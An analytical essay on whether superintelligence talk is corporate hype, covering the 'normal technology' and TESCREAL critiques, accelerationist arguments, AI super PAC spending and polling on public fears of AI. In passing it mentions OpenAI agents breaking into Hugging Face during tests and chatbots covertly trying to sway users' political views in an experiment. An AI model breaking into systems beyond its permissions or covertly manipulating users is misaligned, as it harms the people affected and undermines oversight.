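### Is talk of superintelligence company hype?

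Critics of the AI companies argue that superintelligence is mainly a sales pitch, starting from the premise that companies gain when people think it is close. That premise is true. Safe Superintelligence reached its $32 billion valuation on that prospect alone, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Other businesses benefit too. The day after Trump's order, Michael Dell, whose company sells servers, titled a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits.

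The argument also depends on the companies claiming more than they know, and sometimes they clearly have. Zuckerberg told investors that superintelligence was in sight without giving them any way to check. Musk wrote three days after the order that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was now acing accounting tests, which is impressive but has little to do with surpassing people at everything. But many outside experts underestimated what AI would do in mathematics, so a bold forecast from a company isn't always an exaggeration.

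On this view, warnings sell a product as effectively as promises do, as critics of the open letters had said. Basu writes that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while telling investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus is an odd place to advertise a danger, because companies list risks there partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding them. The warning therefore shows what Anthropic's lawyers thought prudent as much as what its founders believe.

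The argument's last premise is that the companies are the main source of the belief, since otherwise their motives can't explain why it spread. This is the weakest premise, because the ideas are much older than the companies. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vinge a singularity in 1993, when neither had an AI company to promote, and Legg finished his thesis before DeepMind had any investors. But companies can still exaggerate an old idea or leave out parts of it, such as Good's condition about control, which they seldom mention when they launch products.

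Defenders also point to people who have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google before he warned about AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to shut down the most advanced AI development. Critics can answer that such people have reputations, book sales or donations at stake, but those interests are much smaller than shares in a trillion-dollar company. Some of these people are also campaigning against the companies' plans, so it is hard to treat them as part of the marketing.

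The most general reply is that a motive does not refute a claim. A drug company profits when patients believe its drug works, but the drug may still work, and doctors find out by looking at trials. The motive does make the company's own statements weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is close. If a company with shares to sell would announce that AGI was close with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, its announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to about 33%. If an expert with no stake would say the same with 90% probability if it were true and 30% if it were false, the expert's statement should raise the estimate from 30% to about 56%.

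So the hype argument is a good reason to ignore most of what the companies announce, but not to believe the opposite, because the same calculation never lowers the estimate below 30%. To learn more, people have to look at how AI systems perform in outside tests and at decisions that require the companies to give something up.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is a modest example of such a decision. The companies negotiated its AGI clause in private, with no public to impress, and each stood to lose money if the other got its way. This suggests they thought AGI was possible enough to be worth arguing over. The evidence is weaker because the test they reportedly chose for AGI measured profits instead of intelligence.

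## Rival expectations and the money behind them

Nick Bostrom, Sam Altman and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about much, but all three think AI could become far more capable than people and that this would change nearly everything. Some computer scientists expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Researchers who study discrimination and corporate power argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Some investors agree that AI will be enormously powerful, but think the real danger is that frightened people will slow it down.

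### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a 15,000-word essay in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses "normal" to mean that people and institutions will shape what AI does to society, mostly over decades. It counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. Narayanan and Kapoor object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as "akin to a separate species", a line that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted when it recommended the essay. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

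The argument distinguishes between stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products, from early adoption until people and organisations have adapted to them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated early adoption with the example of individuals making simple apps with AI.

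Each stage has its own speed. Suppose a diagnostic system takes four years to invent and sixteen years to become a product, win approval and change how hospitals work. If AI made invention ten times faster, the first stage would take under five months, but the total would fall only from 20 years to 16.4. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distrust exam scores as a guide to economic effects, because law exams, for example, test only a small part of what lawyers do.

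They recommend policies that make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. They oppose drastic limits on who may build advanced AI, partly because these would concentrate power in a few companies. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students, points out that the government of a country like Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it is not.

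Events in 2026 support the distinction between stages. AI made startling progress in mathematics, but Jason Furman still found the signs of higher productivity debatable. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that it had released the model only to selected cyber defenders, which slowed diffusion. Voters also slowed diffusion in November by rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

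Programming is a difficult case for the forecast of slow economic change, since AI took over most of it at Anthropic within a year and a half. An AI company can use its own inventions as soon as they work, without waiting for a regulator or a hospital board. An intelligence explosion would need AI to spread only through a handful of laboratories, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent one, though it would delay some of the effects. AI can also do harm before it is widely adopted. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests, before anybody had bought them. That incident is stronger evidence against relying on existing institutions than against the forecast.

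In a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But the reply argues that it does not follow from gradual effects that AI is normal, because a technology could arrive gradually and still change human life more than any before it.

Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after the release of GPT-5, which disappointed many people. The surge puzzled Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in their companion guide to the essay that readers persuaded by that disappointment may not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, a brilliant model doesn't refute it. Rapid and largely unsupervised use of AI in medicine, courts or power grids would be much stronger evidence against it.

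The idea has spread through a university institute, a newsletter and reading lists. Its authors are expanding the essay into a book. It has no equivalent of the fellowships and career grants that donors provide in AI safety. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, predicts that the phrase will catch on and that people will misread it. The reviewer adds that the argument gives no reason to oppose laws against harms AI is causing now, such as deepfakes.

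### Present harms and the TESCREAL argument

Those harms are the main concern of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on people with little power over it. In 2024 she and Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in *First Monday*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope of spreading through the universe and remaking it with technology, and rationalism here means the movement around LessWrong.

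The paper claims that these movements share members and ideas, descend from eugenics, and produced the leading AI companies. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains at most half of the race to AGI, because DeepMind's founders wanted to build it before Google saw any money in it. Torres thinks that without these ideologies, people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today.

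The link between the movements and the companies is well documented, for example in Legg's debt to Kurzweil and Altman's to Yudkowsky. Torres's counterfactual is harder to accept, because the Extropians organised only in the late 1980s. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was already warning about machines dominating people in 1960, as Wang (2024) recounts in *Contesting AI Safety*, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

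The link to eugenics is even weaker, since a shared ancestor does not show that today's members want what Huxley wanted. Gebru and Torres answer that the habit of ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence has survived. This fairly describes some writing about superintelligence, but many safety researchers test whether a model lies or follows instructions and never rank people.

The inference is that AI safety has inherited the movements' priorities and therefore neglects harm to particular groups. Silva and Oduro (2026) tested part of this in *Whose Safety?*, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm that affects society directly, compared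 with 78% of ethics papers.

These figures are poor evidence that safety research has eugenic ancestry. The models had to put each paper in one category, and the instructions defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would hardly ever have counted as safety. Race is also rare in the rest of machine learning. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on it, 55% of them at the three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven conferences, or one in 590. At that rate, 2,182 safety papers would include about four. Finding none suggests that safety researchers neglect race much as their colleagues do, which is still a failing.

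Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe the field very differently in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found a lot of work on current systems. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. But they searched for words such as "robust" as well as "safe", while Silva and Oduro put robustness in a separate category, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating the field with existential risk drives away engineers who don't share that concern.

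Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence in the rules that AI companies write for themselves, because these rules reflect decisions about which harms can delay a release. Most companies' frameworks for dangerous models list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as reasons to act, but have no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in hiring or housing. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere.

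At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the same complaint using the example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, asking "is that not existential for her?" Wang quotes this as a question about whose safety counts. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether concern about extinction reduces concern about women threatened in this way.

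Critics of this kind also have donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017 and studies the power of technology companies. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The money is for work on democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part of it will pay for research on present harms, and little is likely to pay for criticism of longtermism.

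Critics who depend on the same few foundations are no more independent of one another than AI safety researchers who share a funder. But those foundations made most of their money outside AI, so their wealth depends less on who wins the argument.

### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he called enemies, which put him in opposition to both Bostrom and Gebru.

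Effective accelerationism, often written e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its name mocks effective altruism. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". He and others argued that life and markets naturally capture more energy and become more complex, and that people should help this along even if machines eventually replace them. The obvious objection is that a natural tendency needn't be good, since epidemics also grow exponentially if nobody interferes.

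Andreessen's argument about lost lives is better because it shows a trade-off. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. But if the same delay reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused, even without counting future generations. The disagreement is therefore about how large the danger is and whether a delay would reduce it. In the manifesto, Andreessen mostly dismisses the danger instead of estimating it.

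In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object that Andreessen treats AI less as a technology than as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", a substance that dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would make a similar complaint, since they think those institutions determine how fast AI can do any good. Andreessen is closer to the people he attacks than to Narayanan and Kapoor, because he also expects machine intelligence to transform everything.

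### Leading the Future and its opponents

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts for the committee and its affiliates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

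A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent, the non-profit Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic has disclosed two gifts of $20 million, in February and July 2026. Anthropic says both were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. Even so, money for education lets the group spend more of its other donations on candidates. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Dario Amodei personally gave the network's committees $1 million, and Jan Leike, the former FHI researcher now at Anthropic, gave $400,000.

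The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

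The networks then became cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the industry's biggest effort in such a race, two committees in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

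Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and Public First's own Republican arm had spent $857,000 on a losing candidate in Florida. Republicans did badly overall that night, which explains much of the outcome regardless of AI. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

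A high success rate would not have proved much either. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that advertised victories in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

### The charge of spreading fear for gain

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules in its own favour. Andreessen had made a broader charge in 2023, writing that people who work on AI risk professionally are paid to be doomers.

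Anthropic could gain from some of the policies it supports. A safety audit that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but all the revenue of one earning $10 million. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exporting advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei replied to Sacks that the California transparency law Anthropic supported exempts smaller developers. Anthropic has since proposed that governments should be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, and its own models would be among the first affected.

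The charge applies less well to the non-profits. MIRI's staff earn salaries by warning about AI, but a worldwide halt would end the demand for much of their work. The charge also applies to Sacks and Andreessen, who both belong to an industry that profits from fast growth in technology.

Secrecy about donors makes the safety groups' defence harder. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concludes that at least $5.5 million raised by Public First Action must have come from donors the group had not named, because Anthropic's gifts can't be spent on elections. Leading the Future also has an arm that doesn't disclose its donors, Build American AI.

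### Comparing the money

How large each election network looks depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own total, including non-profits | About $140 million | $80 million by June 2026, before Anthropic's second gift |
| Money raised, according to federal filings | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spending on federal candidates | $37.6 million | $23.3 million by 22 October |
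| The same without the Bores race | $29.4 million | $10.1 million |

Spending on candidates is the fairest comparison because both networks must report it. Leading the Future spent about 60% more than Public First overall, and nearly three times as much outside the Bores race, though its total includes the last days of the campaign. Citation Needed's *Crypto and AI PACs* explains that committees report spending sooner than income, which is why Public First appears to have spent more than it raised.

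The networks' own totals are much less reliable. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Filings for the same period showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The difference may be pledges or money held by non-profits that don't publish their accounts. Federal figures also leave out state races, where AI committees have been active in California, Texas, Illinois and elsewhere.

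Grants are larger than any of these sums. Manifund's list of AI safety funders adds up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, while Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Leading the Future's reported income averaged about $65 million a year over its first 15 months. So the people most worried about advanced AI have far more charitable money than either the critics of present harms or the accelerationists' main committee. The accelerationists need charity less, though, because companies are already spending vastly more on building AI quickly.

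Even the yearly figures are not directly comparable, because Humanity AI's is a pledge, while Manifund's include targets and some money for pandemics. Money linked to OpenAI also reaches both sides, since the OpenAI Foundation funds AI safety and OpenAI's president helps fund the campaign against regulation. There is no comparable total for the view that AI is a normal technology, which is funded mainly through academic salaries.

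A research grant may produce an argument that changes what people expect of AI, whereas election money mostly buys influence over lawmakers, since most of the more than 175 advertisements in a public library of the committees' work do not discuss AI (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

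## What changed public expectations

The organisations that warned about superintelligence or promised it certainly spread their ideas. They changed public expectations only if ordinary people came across those ideas and changed their minds because of them, and would not have done so anyway. Testing this means studying the public, most of whom have never heard of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

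### Paying for an audience

For years most of these organisations hardly tried to reach the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety community deliberately kept the public out, partly because it feared that political attention would start a race. Its members wrote long posts for one another and spoke privately to executives and officials.

Open Philanthropy funded educational videos for which AI was only one of the intended subjects. In December 2021 it gave Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated educational videos, a two-year contract worth €2,413,800. The money was for translations and for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, according to Open Philanthropy. A second contract, worth €2,658,344, followed in March 2022 for short videos on platforms such as TikTok, bringing the total to about €5.1 million.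 Open Philanthropy said only "some" of the short videos would cover the same topics. Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio* records a $2.32 million award to the studio in January 2022 for animated videos introducing effective altruism. Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio* lists the studio's last award as a $245,000 "exit grant" in October 2023.

More recent programmes focus on AI. Manifund reports that the Future of Life Institute pays online creators through its Digital Media Accelerator, and that Coefficient Giving's open call for training and community projects also covers media. The eight-week Frame Fellowship trains creators to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organised a march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

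Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, supports reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer. It says its funders have no control over what its journalists write. That protects individual stories, but donors can still influence how much newspapers cover AI. If a donor pays for a reporter who writes fifty articles a year about AI, the newspaper runs fifty more articles on the subject than it otherwise might.

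Some funders set limits on tone. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. A message that has little effect on most readers can still matter a great deal if it moves one of them to violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old over a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house, and he had reportedly written online about extinction from AI.

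Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risk "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Open Philanthropy published both Kurzgesagt contracts, so that funding was not secret. But it says it doesn't usually publish pages for contracts of this kind, so outsiders can't tell how many others there were. Andreessen himself helps fund Leading the Future, a network with an arm that does not disclose its donors.

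Funding for videos and articles does not guarantee that people notice them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at what people typed into search engines. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through both open letters of 2023 and the British AI summit that autumn. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The data suggests that few people who heard the warnings looked for more information, but it doesn't measure news coverage or how many people read the news without searching.

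### What the polls show

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. Three American series come closest. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves people mainly excited, mainly concerned, or both equally. The polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how many people think AI does more harm than good.

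| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race | Gallup: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% in November–December | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 45% in March–April | 39% |

Nearly all of the rise Pew measured came between December 2022 and August 2023. Those two polls used the same wording, which differed slightly from the 2021 question. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks before the December poll began. By the August poll, the public had also seen GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction, so the dates alone don't show how much of the rise was due to the products and how much to the warnings.

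More surprisingly, between 2023 and 2026 Pew's and YouGov's figures ended close to where they started, even though campaigners grew much richer and louder and AI went from writing passable essays to proving famous conjectures. Pew's figure stayed within two points of its starting level. YouGov's figure on extinction fell ten points, then recovered to one point below where it began. MarketingProfs reported the low point as 36%, and 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

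Expectations about AI's effect on jobs did change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac University polls (2026), the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in under a year. Among adults under 30, general concern also kept rising in Pew's surveys, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Unemployment was never the main subject of MIRI, Bostrom's institute or the Future of Life Institute, so they deserve little credit for the expectation that has grown most.

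YouGov (2026) asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Of those surveyed, 10% said it already was, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, and 27% thought it unlikely.

Polls paid for by campaigners tend to produce higher figures. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for tighter rules on AI, had YouGov put the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI to 1,001 voters, and 70% agreed. That was 24 points higher than the share who had expressed concern in a YouGov poll that April, but the two questions measure different things. Someone can agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without expecting it to happen, and a worthy statement is easy to agree with. When Harvard students put the same statement to undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

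YouGov tested how wording affected support for a pause. Its first poll on the pause letter mentioned the technology leaders who had signed it, and 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause. A few days later, YouGov gave new respondents one of three versions of the question. Support was 61% with the original wording, 57% with no mention of the letter, and 60% when the question also gave the critics' case. Mentioning the letter raised support by about four points. Support under the original wording fell eight points between the two polls, perhaps because the preceding questions had changed or because the news had faded.

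Polls without a campaigner's backing differ from one another just as much. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of people in an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports 27% for a similar question the following summer. The 26-point gap is better evidence about the polls than about AI.

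People readily express this sort of concern. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Fewer people were concerned about humanity ending at all (43%) than about it ending through AI, which makes sense only if naming a cause prompts the worry. Jain found that only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but still did not list AI.

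Alarm seemed to spike in September 2026, after a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in public and another put the chance of extinction within ten years above one in ten. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared that month. By the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people worried much more about other people misusing AI. These questions differ from YouGov's, so the higher figures may not mean that concern grew. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

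### What a warning does to its readers

Polls can't reveal why people changed their minds. Experiments can, because the control group stands in for a public that never saw the message.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In three online studies during 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read either nothing or five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

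The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale of one to five, the average rise was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 readers in 100 moved up one point and the other 72 did not move. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third study was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

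The studies tested the complaint, made by Timnit Gebru's allies and many others, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, and found no consistent sign of such distraction. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This difference was just short of statistical significance after correction, and it disappeared in the third study. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. The complaint therefore looks wrong about the public's worries, but it could still be right about research grants or legislators' time, which the studies did not measure.

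Longer reading seems to change opinions more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans several pages of articles and asked for their views before and after. Some read about AI systems that "think" and "make decisions", while others read the same facts without the humanlike words. The wording made little or no difference to their views. But 97 people read a packet of articles about catastrophe, which the researchers called "Doomsday", and their opinions shifted substantially. Critics who blame humanlike vocabulary for hype may therefore be overestimating its effect, at least within a single sitting.

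Views also shifted among the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions for about 48 more from the audience and from a physicist who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

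The speaker and his host ran this study without a control group, and the participants had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world. Before the talk, they put the risk at about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher had said 5% in 2023. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, because people who have heard an argument before have already adjusted to it.

All of these studies measured opinions within minutes. If a reading raised concern by six points and half of the remaining effect faded each month, about a tenth of a point would be left after six months. But if the same person read something similar every month, the effect just after each reading would build towards twelve points. Results from a single session can't show whether a campaign achieves nothing or works by repetition.

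Participants in an experiment also have to concentrate. Hou and colleagues paid theirs $16.50 and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, whereas a person scrolling past a video can leave after two seconds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment that avoided this problem by having chatbots covertly try to influence people who were using them for their own purposes. After eight weeks, those people's political views had barely changed. Earlier experiments, in which people had to sit through an argument with a chatbot, had found large effects. Warnings about AI may have more effect than the chatbots did, because most adults have firmer opinions about politics than about superintelligence. But the field experiment is still a good reason to treat the effects found in survey experiments as upper limits.

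It is also easier to change people's opinions than to get them to act. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. They attribute the weak response to extinction to three causes: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find the danger remote from their own lives. The researchers want to mobilise the public against AI risks, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the subject. Their finding is more credible because many of their allies don't welcome it.

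### Using the machines

An obvious rival explanation is that people formed their expectations by using ChatGPT or watching somebody else use it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who think computers are more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022 (YouGov, 2026), and few people who hold that view are likely to have got it from a philosophy book.

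It is less clear whether using AI makes people more afraid of it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. But adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, and if young people also used AI more, age could explain much of the gap.

By 2026 the pattern for AI's overall effects was the opposite. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. People who like AI use it more, so this doesn't show that using it makes anyone less worried. People can also find a tool helpful and think its successors could be dangerous. In the survey where 53% expected AI to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had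 used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

The Annenberg survey interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

Experience with AI products also does not easily explain why public concern levelled off after 2023. AI has improved enormously since then, so concern should have kept rising if people revised their expectations with each improvement. It seems more likely that ChatGPT gave the public one large surprise by showing that a machine could hold a conversation, and that most people did not notice later advances in mathematics and programming.

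### Two imaginary worlds

The period before November 2022 was close to a world with the institutes but no products. Bostrom's book had been a bestseller, thousands of researchers had signed the 2015 letter, and Musk had compared AI to demons and nuclear weapons, but nobody had released a capable chatbot. Pew's figure moved from 37% to 38% in the last year of that period, when Kurzgesagt was already under contract, and AI researchers' forecasts had barely moved in six years. The comparison is imperfect because people already had voice assistants and recommendation systems, and Pew did not ask about superintelligence.

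If ChatGPT and every model since had been released without the institutes, letters and grants, people would still fear for their jobs and would still have seen *The Terminator*. Geoffrey Hinton might well have left Google and said much the same things. (This assumes the same AI companies would exist, though some might not without the institutes.) The other threats in YouGov's April 2023 poll give a crude idea of how many people would worry about extinction. AI concerned 46% of Americans, asteroids 37% and alien invasion 25%. If AI without campaigners had concerned as many people as asteroids did, the campaigners would account for nine of AI's 46 points. If it had concerned only as many as alien invasion did, they would account for 21. Both figures are probably too high, because ChatGPT would have made the threat from AI seem closer even without campaigners, and no new product did that for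 asteroids or aliens.

Without the pause letter, the bigger difference would be in what pollsters asked. YouGov asked its first question about extinction within days of the letter's release, in a poll that quoted it. Had there been no letter, pollsters would probably have stuck to jobs, cheating and privacy for longer, and politicians would have had no percentage to quote about human extinction.

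The effects of the institutes and of products like ChatGPT can't simply be added together to explain the rise in Pew's figure. It was 38% when the institutes were active but people had almost no experience of ChatGPT, and 52% once people had both. Nobody knows what it would have been with the products alone. If it would have been 50%, the institutes added two points to the rise, and if 42%, they added ten. If it would have stayed at 38%, the whole fourteen-point rise depended on having both. The closest thing to a test would be to ask the same poll question before and after ChatGPT's release in a country where people took it up quickly but newspapers hardly mentioned the letters.
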